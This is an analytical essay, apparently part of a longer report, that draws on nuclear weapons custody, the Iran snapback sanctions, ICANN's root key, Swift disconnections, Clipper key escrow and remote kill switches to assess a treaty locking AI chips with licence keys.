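The United States' offer to give up its nuclear monopoly was more generous than most chip proposals. Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, once it was fully in operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons or the plants that could make them, and the United States would have lost most of its lead. By contrast, a supplier state that kept the key to a chip lock would keep its lead.

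Balance through location does not carry over well to a key. Each atomic plant would have given its host something useful if the Authority collapsed, but one share of a key is useless on its own. Dispersing the data centres would be a closer equivalent. A thief could also copy a key without anyone noticing and license chips the same day, so there might be no warning and no year to respond.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to the analogy with uranium. The paper argues that computing power is a good point of control because it can be detected, measured and withheld, and because few firms make the chips. It also lists progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of such control. Better algorithms reduce the computing power an AI system needs, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb.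 The agency would therefore need to revise its list of dangerous activities more often than Baruch's would have needed revising, although he too wanted constant re-examination.

### From two keys to one code

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles that neither government could fire alone. A Royal Air Force officer had a key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer had a key that armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision. Italy hosted 30 Jupiter missiles and Turkey 15 on similar terms. Like a threshold signature that requires both of two shares, these arrangements let either the host or the United States block a launch.

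During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy secretly assured the Soviet Union, without consulting the Turkish government, that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. They were never fired, and they were gone by the end of April 1963. Turkey's key let it veto a launch but gave it no say in whether it kept the missiles. A state with one share of a chip key would be in a similar position if the supplier stopped selling it new chips or spare parts.

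The arrangement also relied on American guards to stop host countries from taking the bombs and warheads. In 1960, members of the US Congress toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later described seeing allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American with a rifle. He and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, then promoted putting an electromechanical lock inside the weapon. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

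A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The United States alone controls the codes for its bombs stationed abroad, so a host country that seized one would have to defeat the lock to use it. The host can still refuse to take part where its own pilots fly the aircraft. The locks therefore shifted control towards the United States, because they enforced its consent but not the host's.

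Locks of this kind also depend on the people who run them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force kept the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. A government that cared more about keeping chips running than about the treaty could similarly weaken a signing machine by setting it to approve every request.

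Ukraine is the closest historical parallel to a state that leaves the treaty with locked chips. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the means to launch them. Some experts thought Ukraine could have gained working control in 12 to 18 months. Instead, it gave up the weapons in return for security assurances and compensation, and the last warhead left in 1996. Russia's control of the launch codes allowed time for negotiation, though it did not determine the outcome. A chip lock that held for a year could also allow time to negotiate, even if the target state's engineers eventually broke it.

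A host without the code to a nuclear weapon loses nothing from day to day, because the weapon sits unused almost all the time, whereas a chip stops doing paid work within days if it has no licence. American troops also stay with the weapons in Europe, while locked chips would sit in the target's buildings among its engineers. The record of permissive action links suggests that a supplier can keep control of a few thousand guarded devices, which is much easier than controlling millions of unguarded ones.

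### A fleet with no agreed trigger

The United States proposed the Multilateral Force in the early 1960s, partly to give West Germany a role in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. In the main version, several NATO members would jointly own 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris nuclear missiles. Sailors from at least three countries would serve on every ship. The US Navy tested the idea in 1964 and 1965 with a multinational crew on a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*.

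The practical side worked fairly well, but the governments never agreed on who could order the missiles to be fired. The United States insisted on a veto. If every major participant also had a veto, the fleet could do no more than the Americans could already do alone, and it might do less. Some West German officials hoped for a later move to majority voting, perhaps with a European force that did not need American consent. Britain proposed a different fleet with different veto arrangements, and France refused to join. The Soviet Union opposed any plan that gave West Germany a share in control.

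President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the proposed consortium faded. NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which members discuss nuclear policy but have no shared power to launch. The United States, as the supplier, kept the control it already had. The same could happen with chips if the United States controlled licences while its allies negotiated over a joint service.

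A unanimity rule would have made the fleet hard to use, but the same rule for chip licences makes a shutdown easy, because any member can cause one by withholding approval. Members of a chip consortium would therefore worry less about a veto preventing a shutdown than about an ally shutting down chips without their agreement.

Members should find it somewhat easier to agree on a chip shutdown than on a missile launch, because a shutdown, unlike a launch, can be reversed, and they would have days to decide rather than perhaps minutes. The allies also had less need to agree about the fleet because the American arsenal already protected them. The Multilateral Force therefore shows the risk of leaving the decision rule until last, but it is weak evidence that a consortium for chips would fail.

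### Fuel under rules fixed in advance

An agency can hold something that states need without putting every request to a vote. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel a typical large reactor for about three years, at a metallurgical plant in Öskemen, Kazakhstan. The agency's board approved the project in 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, and the uranium arrived in 2019. Donors paid about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, with money from the investor Warren Buffett.

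The IAEA's board set the rules for releasing fuel before the bank had any. A state can buy from the bank only if its supply has been interrupted and it cannot get fuel from the market or another government. It must also have a full inspection agreement with the agency. The agency's latest annual findings must show no diversion of nuclear material in the state, and the board must have no open issue about its compliance. The Director General checks these conditions and signs a contract based on a model the board has already approved. The buyer pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency replace the fuel.

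These rules leave little room for an unrelated trade dispute to affect the decision, and a chip agency could adopt similar conditions for issuing licences. But the condition about open issues would be dangerous in a chip treaty, because a rival could stop a state's licences just by persuading the board to investigate an accusation. It would be better to require a formal finding of a breach before the agency withholds licences.

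No state is known to have bought fuel from the bank, so nobody knows whether the rules would hold in a serious political dispute. Refusing a state fuel would also do much less harm than refusing it a chip licence, because the buyer would already have lost its normal supplier and a reactor can typically run for a year or more on the fuel inside it. Fuel has to leave Kazakhstan through a neighbouring country, so the IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China. A chip agency could send a digital licence by any route, so it would depend less on its host's neighbours.

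### How snapback turned the veto round

The sanctions on Iran are the closest test of a power that ends a benefit unless several states agree to continue it. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

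The Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Under the Security Council's ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. Resolution 2231 solved this with a procedure known as snapback.

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so, as a draft resolution in the Jewish Virtual Library recalls.
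3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

Continuing Iran's sanctions relief now required nine votes and no veto, so a veto could end the relief, but Russia could not preserve it by voting no. France, Britain and the United States could each start the process of restoring sanctions and then veto the resolution that would have stopped it. Germany could also start the process, but had no veto.

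A licence lock also ends a benefit by default. Under snapback, though, sanctions relief continued without renewal until a state complained. Negotiators could design chip licences the same way, with automatic signing until a member complained and a vote to continue after that. This would spare compliant states from regular political votes. But Resolution 2231 required only that the complaining state believe there was a serious breach, so the same rule for chips would let one government start a shutdown on its own judgement. Requiring inspectors to confirm the breach would reduce that danger.

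The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement had not changed its right to use the procedure. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government enforced them.

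If a chip lock had needed every holder's signature, the departed holder could have stopped the chips by withholding its own, even if all the others thought it had lost the right to refuse. The treaty would need a way to replace a departing holder's share without that holder's help. Licences built on FROST would need a signing threshold that the remaining holders could meet alone, and a plan made in advance for them to create new shares.

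### The sanctions return in 2025

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay it if Iran returned to talks, restored inspectors' access and accounted for its enriched uranium. They also faced a deadline, because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. Russia was to take over the Council's presidency at the start of October. Holders of a temporary power have a reason to use it before it expires, and a chip treaty that gave the key holder a temporary mandate could create the same pressure.

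On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the relief until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for diplomacy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Their proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, though the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives the date as 28 September.

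The relief got only four of the nine votes it required, so no Western government needed to use its veto. The change of default was decisive, because if the states that opposed relief had instead been trying to impose new sanctions, they would have had nine votes but Russia or China could have vetoed the measure.

Russia and China refused to accept the result. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), the complaining states first had to exhaust the deal's dispute procedure. The three European governments had begun that procedure in January 2020 and considered this enough. Russia and China also argue that the West lost the right to snapback through its own breaches, especially the American exit in 2018 (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*).

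Their objections could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but they have weakened enforcement. The sanctions committee formally exists again, but a year later it still had no chair (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The Council also never approved the experts who were supposed to monitor compliance. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed to extend the experts' mandate and won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal (Gulf News, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The automatic rule covered the sanctions, but staffing and monitoring still depended on Council decisions that could be vetoed.

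UN sanctions work only if national authorities inspect cargo, freeze accounts and refuse sales. A chip lock would avoid part of this problem because a chip without a licence stops whether or not other governments approve. But an agency that held a key would also need inspectors, a budget and an up-to-date register of chips. If hostile members could block those, they could make a shutdown inaccurate or impossible without voting on it. The treaty should protect the inspections, budget and register with the same default as the licences.

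### Iran's answers to sanctions and to bombing

Military attacks came both before and after the snapback, so Iran's response is easy to misread. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and the United States joined by striking nuclear sites. Iran's parliament then passed a law to suspend cooperation with the agency. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted for it, according to *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, a report by Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster linked to Hezbollah. The law made cooperation depend on conditions such as the safety of nuclear sites and scientists and recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium.

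This cannot have been a response to the snapback, which the European governments started two months later. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones. Iranian officials link the refusal to the attacks, and a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) says the attacks also led to the alleged non-compliance.

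Iran's direct response to the snapback was milder. The government recalled its ambassadors from Britain, France and Germany for consultations and called the return of sanctions legally void. Iran's UN mission compared the European move to the failed American attempt of 2020. Iranian ministers also said that the inspection agreement they had reached with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September 2025 no longer applied. They formally ended it that November after the agency's board passed a critical resolution, so the snapback was only one of the reasons.

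| Date | What other states did | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law and closed the bombed sites to inspectors |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions returned through snapback | Rejected them as void, recalled three ambassadors and abandoned the Cairo agreement |
| From February 2026 | A new war brought further strikes on nuclear sites | Continued to refuse access, while members of parliament registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
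| September 2026 | The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council | Rejected the decision and offered inspections only as part of a wider agreement |

The new war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iranian members of parliament have since registered at least ten bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Al-Manar, though one member said he had drafted his more than a year earlier. Supporters sent a bill to the parliament's presiding board in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. On 23 November the head of the parliament's security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to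 leave. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg carried his remarks in *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) and reported no such decision.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board returned the dispute over inspections to the Security Council by the ordinary route, voting 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran for non-compliance. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. Iran's president said later that month that his country would accept verification within a diplomatic agreement. But by November Iran's mission was saying that normal inspections could not resume in abnormal circumstances, according to Mehr News' *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*.

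This sequence somewhat supports the view that a target escalates less after a legal sanction than after an attack. Iran took its most serious step, closing the bombed sites to inspectors, after the strikes of June 2025, and it was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than a year after the snapback. But nobody can observe what Iran would have done after only the strikes or only the snapback. The bombing had already damaged its programme and reduced its cooperation before the sanctions returned, so Iran had fewer ways left to respond to them.

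The snapback also did not achieve what the European governments wanted. By late 2026, inspectors had not regained access to the bombed sites, and the agency could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The threat was credible in the sense that the European governments carried it out, but it did not change Iran's behaviour during the 30 days in which Iran could have avoided the snapback.

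The snapback probably hurt Iran much less than a chip shutdown would hurt a state that relied on AI. Iran had been under severe American sanctions since 2018, so its trade was already weak when the UN measures were added. China and Russia also gave it diplomatic support and did not recognise the restored sanctions. A state that lost most of its computing power within a week would have more to regain by giving in but also more reason to retaliate, and Iran's fairly mild response is a poor guide to which it would choose.

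## Shared and private control of civilian systems

Banks, internet users and factories already depend on systems that someone else could cut them off from. Some of these systems divide control among several people, and others leave it with one company. In practice, the most important factor was which governments had legal power over the operator.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or Russia's .ru, and the servers responsible for it. Digital signatures protect the root zone against forgery, and they all depend on one private key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California, is responsible for that key. An ICANN affiliate operates it as part of the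 Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

The key-signing key (KSK) for the internet's root zone is the closest working example of shared custody. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded facilities, one in California and one in Virginia. Activating a device takes three of seven crypto officers, who come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the US company that publishes the root zone.

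About four times a year, officers travel to one of the facilities for a signing ceremony.

1. Each officer brings a metal key to a safe deposit box, which holds a smartcard.
2. Three officers' cards go into the device, one at a time, to activate it.
3. Staff check that the request for signatures matches the one Verisign sent, and the device signs it.
4. The officers stay until the device is off. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an IANA page, they also report back to the wider internet community on how the ceremony went.

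ICANN broadcasts its key ceremonies online. IANA's policy sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes and the witnesses.

A different group of seven people guards against the loss of the devices. Each holds one share of a master key that decrypts the backups, and any five can combine their shares to recover the key, as in Shamir's secret sharing method. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share, a check that a chip treaty could easily copy.

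The crypto officers have less power than a threshold signature would give them. Their cards unlock a complete key inside one machine, so they have to trust the machine and the staff who maintain it. In principle, five of the seven could block a signature by staying away. But under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers are unavailable and time is short, staff may drill open the deposit boxes on camera and sign without the officers. If the people with recovery shares are unavailable, staff may create a temporary key. The procedure covers unforeseen events, which would presumably include a mass refusal.

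ICANN has needed this flexibility. In February 2020 a jammed safe lock delayed a ceremony for several days, until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept officers at home, so some of them mailed their metal keys to the staff, who produced nine months of signatures at once instead of the usual three.

The officers therefore act more as witnesses, who make secret misuse difficult, than as veto holders. This works for the root zone because almost nobody wants signing to stop. In a chip treaty, the same emergency rules would let staff license a targeted state's chips after the key holders had refused. Without emergency rules, a pandemic could halt everyone's chips. One compromise would let staff extend existing licences for a few weeks, except for states the key holders had already voted to suspend.

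A temporary key also works only because networks can switch to a new public key. ICANN first replaced the root key in 2018, a year later than planned because it feared some networks weren't ready. A chip with the public key wired into its circuits could never make that change.

IANA's policy allows the root key to sign only the root zone's own list of public keys. Verisign uses another key to sign the entries for .com, .ru and other top-level domains, and IANA's staff process any changes to those entries. The officers have no say in whether a country keeps its domain.

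They could only try to stop the whole system. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, and once the last one expired, networks that check signatures would reject the root zone's answers for every country. As with Buterin's proposal for AI hardware, nobody could use the key for a selective shutdown. Others would also have time to work around a refusal, because the keys are signed weeks before they are needed. *DNSSEC Information*, another IANA page, lists a ceremony on 12 August 2026 to sign keys for the quarter beginning on 1 October, seven weeks later.

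### Ukraine's request to ICANN

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov, asked ICANN for "strict sanctions" in the domain name system (Fedorov, 2022). He wanted it to revoke .ru and two other Russian domains, permanently or temporarily. According to the reply from ICANN's chief executive (Marby, 2022), Fedorov also wanted ICANN to arrange the revocation of security certificates for Russian websites and to shut down root servers in Russia. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, received a similar request (The Independent, *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand*).

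ICANN refused within two days. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes Marby's reply that ICANN acts to keep the internet's workings out of politics and has "no sanction-levying authority". Marby argued that ICANN's globally agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own, and that changing them to let one country demand this of another would permanently damage trust in the system. He added that people need open access to the internet to get reliable information. ICANN also could not have carried out some of the request, because other organisations issue the certificates and run most of the root servers.

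The refusal protected Russian users from losing their domains at a hostile government's request. It also meant ICANN would not punish a state for a war of aggression, and Marby's reasons would apply equally to a more clear-cut offence. An agency with ICANN's mandate could keep chips running reliably, but it would do little to deter a state from breaking the treaty.

ICANN left .ru in place because of its mandate, not because custody of the root key was shared. Its staff never asked the crypto officers, who could neither have removed .ru nor prevented its removal. A chip agency that divided custody the same way but had a duty to punish violators might have acted differently.

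Ukraine also had no legal power over ICANN, whereas the United States does. Until 2016, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce that gave Washington what Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, call an implicit veto. They think the veto's main purpose was to keep other governments from taking over ICANN. The contract has ended, but ICANN is still a Californian corporation that must obey American courts.

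American victims of attacks linked to Iran won court judgments against its government and tried to seize the .ir domain as payment. The US government sided with ICANN, and in 2016 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because a seizure would harm third parties. Washington was not demanding a disconnection either time, so nobody knows whether ICANN could stay neutral if it did.

### Who disconnected the banks

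The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (Swift) has faced that kind of demand. Swift carries payment instructions between banks, and more than 11,000 institutions use it. It is a cooperative under Belgian law. About 2,400 member institutions elect its 25 directors, and the central banks of the main Western economies and Japan oversee it. Swift says that it is neutral, has no authority to impose sanctions, and follows EU law because it is a Belgian company.

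The first disconnection, in 2012, began with a campaign in the United States. In January, United Against Nuclear Iran, a private group led by former American diplomats, wrote to Swift and accused it of helping Iran finance a nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have allowed, but not required, the US Treasury to sanction Swift and the banks that owned it, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. JTA's *Senate bill would target Iranian bank transactions* described the targets as banks with officers on Swift's board. The bill put pressure on these banks because they depended heavily on access to dollars.

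By 17 February Swift had said it was ready to cut off Iranian banks once it had clarity on a draft EU law, according to a press release from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington group that campaigned for the cut-off (FDD (2012)). The EU then banned services like Swift's to Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift announced the disconnection on 15 March and carried it out two days later. Its chief executive said the EU decision "forces Swift to take action" (Swift (2012)).

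The EU gave the order, in large part because of American pressure. FDD (2018) calls Congress the main driver, but FDD had lobbied for the measure. Farrell and Newman think the EU probably wouldn't have acted without American pressure, but that its own worries about Iran also mattered, and that the United States might have struggled against united European opposition.

The EU decided which Iranian banks lost access to Swift. FDD lists 11 banks under American sanctions that stayed connected. Reports at the time, such as DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012), put the number cut off at about 30, while FDD later counted 16, including the central bank. In January 2016, under the nuclear deal, the EU took many of the disconnected banks off its sanctions list, and Swift then reconnected them.

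In 2018 European law and American demands conflicted. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, which the EU wanted to preserve. On 2 November the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that Swift must disconnect any Iranian bank on the American list as soon as technically possible or risk sanctions itself (Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran Sanctions* (2018)). The EU had a "blocking statute" meant to stop European companies from obeying such sanctions, but three days later Swift suspended some of the banks, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

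Mnuchin's threat is the obvious explanation for the suspension, and no European order required it. Swift didn't say that it was following American orders, and still describes the suspension as a regrettable, isolated step to protect the stability of the financial system. The episode weakens Swift's claim that the sanctions it applies depend on where it is legally based. A chip agency in a neutral country would be open to similar pressure if a powerful state could penalise its staff, suppliers or funders.

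This is the most worrying of the three disconnections for a chip treaty. A state that had abandoned an agreement used a shared system to punish another party, against the wishes of most of the remaining parties. At the time, international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits.

Governments were much more united in 2022. On 26 February the European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States jointly announced that they would remove selected Russian banks from Swift. Ukraine had pressed for this, and Germany had hesitated because of the effect on its energy payments. An EU regulation made the removal a legal requirement, and Swift complied. The first list covered seven banks but left out Sberbank, Russia's largest, and Gazprombank, which handled gas payments. The EU added Sberbank in June, and more banks in 2025.

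The governments had protected their own gas supplies by making the shutdown selective. Members of a chip treaty would be similarly tempted to spare data centres that their own firms relied on. A target country that expected this would find the threat of shutdown less credible, and it might try to make other countries dependent on its data centres before leaving the treaty.

Seats in Swift's institutions did not protect Russia from exclusion. The Bank of Russia and the People's Bank of China belong to a forum, set up in 2012, where central banks share information about Swift's oversight. The forum cannot veto a disconnection. A consortium or agency could offer states similar consultative seats, but a state that feared losing its chips would want a vote.

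Such a service also collects a lot of information about its users. In 1992 Swift refused to give its records to an international body that was investigating money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its records, and Swift secretly supplied them. According to Farrell and Newman, the subpoenas were especially hard for Swift to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Whoever signed chip licences would similarly see how much computing each state was doing, and sometimes when it was preparing something large. A government could abuse that information without shutting down any chips. Backup signing machines would need the same legal protection as the main ones, since any country that hosted one could demand its records.

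Swift's executives disliked their role in enforcing sanctions. Heath (2024), in *Neutrality and Governance in a Weaponized World*, recalls that the chief executive who took over in 2012 feared the network would become the "tool of choice" for American and European sanctions. Three more rounds of disconnections suggest he was largely right. Governments found it easier to ask for another disconnection once they had seen a service shut out a country.

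### The Clipper chip's two custodians

Two key holders offer little protection if they answer to the same government. In April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary scheme to put an encryption chip called Clipper into telephones, with the government holding copies of the secret keys (ACM, 1994). The aim was to let the police listen to encrypted calls when they had legal authority.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government stored a copy in two parts, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and the other at a division of the Treasury. The split was mathematically sound. Decryption required both parts, so a corrupt official or a thief at one agency could not decrypt anything.

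Critics didn't accept this as independent custody because both agencies belonged to the executive branch, under the same president as the FBI. No court or private body held part of the key. The Treasury also had its own investigators, including the Secret Service and the Customs Service. NIST worked closely with the National Security Agency, which had designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret.

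The rules for releasing keys added to the distrust. Police had to certify to the agencies that they had legal authority, but did not have to show the court order. The procedures gave people no legal rights if an agency released a key wrongly. Some lawyers objected even to the word "escrow", because in ordinary escrow a third party holds something for the benefit of both sides, whereas here the government held other people's keys mainly for its own.

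The government partly accepted the criticism. NIST told the Senate in written answers that officials were considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments as alternative custodians. Splitting a key mathematically is easier than finding independent holders for the shares. If the US Commerce Department and State Department each held a share of a chip key, other governments would reasonably count them as one holder.

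Clipper also had a technical flaw that no choice of custodians could fix. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could attach a false identification field to a call. The encryption still worked, but the police could no longer tell which key they needed. Similarly, even a carefully split chip key achieves nothing if the target can run its chips without a licence.

Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government dropped the scheme within a few years. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists earlier authors' explanations, including the spread of cryptographic knowledge, legal challenges, conflict with Congress and industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Poor custody was one complaint among many, so Clipper's failure doesn't show that better custodians would have saved it. There is no known case of the two agencies wrongly releasing a key, but with so few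 telephones in use, their safeguards were barely tested.

### Machines already delivered

A supplier may keep some control over equipment after selling it. The example closest to AI chips is the lithography machines that print their circuits. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which costs more than €200 million and needs regular servicing and software updates. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan.

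In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML could remotely disable chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan (*TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if China invades Taiwan*). All the sources were anonymous. Two said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and two others said that ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could turn the machines off remotely. Another version of the story, the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, links the shut-off to the machines' regular servicing and updates. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024), a technology news site, asked about it.

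The kill switch is therefore unconfirmed, and there is no public record of anyone using one on a lithography machine. There is much better evidence that the machines depend on outside help. In a 2022 television interview, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that the company's factories could not operate after an invasion because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Chinese officials have also said they suspect that Nvidia's AI chips contain remote controls, which Nvidia denies.

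A remote shut-off is an off command, so an invader could defeat it by cutting the network connection before ASML sent the command. The machines' need for service and updates resembles a licence lock with a very long licence, since they would gradually become unusable without ASML's engineers. An invader would find this need harder to get around, but might get months of production first.

Somebody seems to have remotely disabled farm machinery during the war in Ukraine. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of equipment, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that May that some of it had travelled more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. The dealer could track the machines by GPS. The source for the lock was an unnamed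 Ukrainian businessman, who said the thieves seemed to have found consultants to help them bypass it and could still sell the harvesters for parts.

A lock on an AI chip would face the same two responses. The harvesters were far away and in hostile hands when they were locked, as the chips would be. But losing the use of a few stolen harvesters matters little to the state that has them, and no government made a serious engineering effort to unlock them.

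The evidence is firmer for a case in which an intruder sent the command. On the morning of the invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacements. The company confirmed the attack, and Western governments attributed it to Russia. Any remote control over delivered machines creates a channel that an enemy may take over. An intruder at a chip-signing centre could stop new licences, but the chips would not need replacing and would start again once somebody restored the service.

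In both the reported ASML plan and the harvester case, the lawful owner would want the machine to stop. A treaty shutdown would instead disable equipment that the target had bought legally and still possessed, and a supplier that did this to one customer would worry all the others. The two cases provide little evidence about whether a supplier state would accept that consequence.

### How Iran and Russia responded

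Of the states in these cases, only Iran and Russia lost access to a service they relied on, and both faced other measures at the same time. From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic, which kept customers out of their accounts. The United States later charged seven Iranians who it said worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards. The attacks began before Swift disconnected any Iranian bank, so the disconnection can't have started them, but it may have helped prolong them. Iran was also responding to other sanctions and to a cyberattack on its centrifuges.

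In May 2019, six months after the second disconnection, Iran's president announced that the country would stop observing some of the nuclear deal's limits, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect its banking and oil trade. This demand connects the loss of banking to a nuclear step more directly than anything in 2012, but the American sanctions on oil did far more damage than the loss of Swift alone. The Europeans had set up a special payment channel for trade with Iran in January 2019, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023.

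In January 2015, when Western politicians were discussing a Swift ban, Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev said that Russia's response would have no limits. No ban followed at the time, and Russia kept building its own messaging system. On 27 February 2022, the day after the joint announcement on Swift, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert, citing Western sanctions and hostile statements by NATO leaders. The alert was not necessarily a response to the Swift measure, because the same governments had also announced that they would block the Russian central bank's reserves, and several were sending weapons to Ukraine. American officials said they saw no significant change in the nuclear forces' operations.

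The Swift cases are the best evidence on credibility because the threatened cut-off happened each time, although the first required a new European law and the last exempted the banks that mattered most to Europe's gas supply. The most useful cases on abuse are ICANN's refusal, Clipper's custodians and the 2018 Swift disconnection. The cases provide little evidence on escalation. ICANN and Clipper cut nobody off, the harvesters were too minor to fight over, and Iran and Russia were under so many other pressures that nobody can isolate how losing Swift affected their actions.

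## What sanctions data show about acting alone or together

Governments have threatened or imposed economic sanctions more than a thousand times since 1945, compared with only a handful of Swift disconnections. Sanctions resemble a chip shutdown because other states withhold something the target depends on, such as oil, loans or export markets, until the target changes its behaviour. Political scientists have long compared sanctions by one state with sanctions by several. Their research is the closest large body of evidence on whether a shutdown threat would be more effective coming from a single key holder or a group.

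### How two datasets count success

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the older dataset, which in its 1990 edition covers sanctions since 1914. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what was asked, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count a product of nine or more as a success. About a third of cases succeed by this measure. Satisfying angry voters at home does not count as success, as Hufbauer explains in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) accepted only five of the 40 successes they claimed, partly because he thought military force had decided many of the others.

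The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset is much larger. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended with only a threat. Among the 1,024 cases with a known outcome, the sanctioning side succeeded in 37.5 per cent if success means that the target gave in at least partly, and in 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count.

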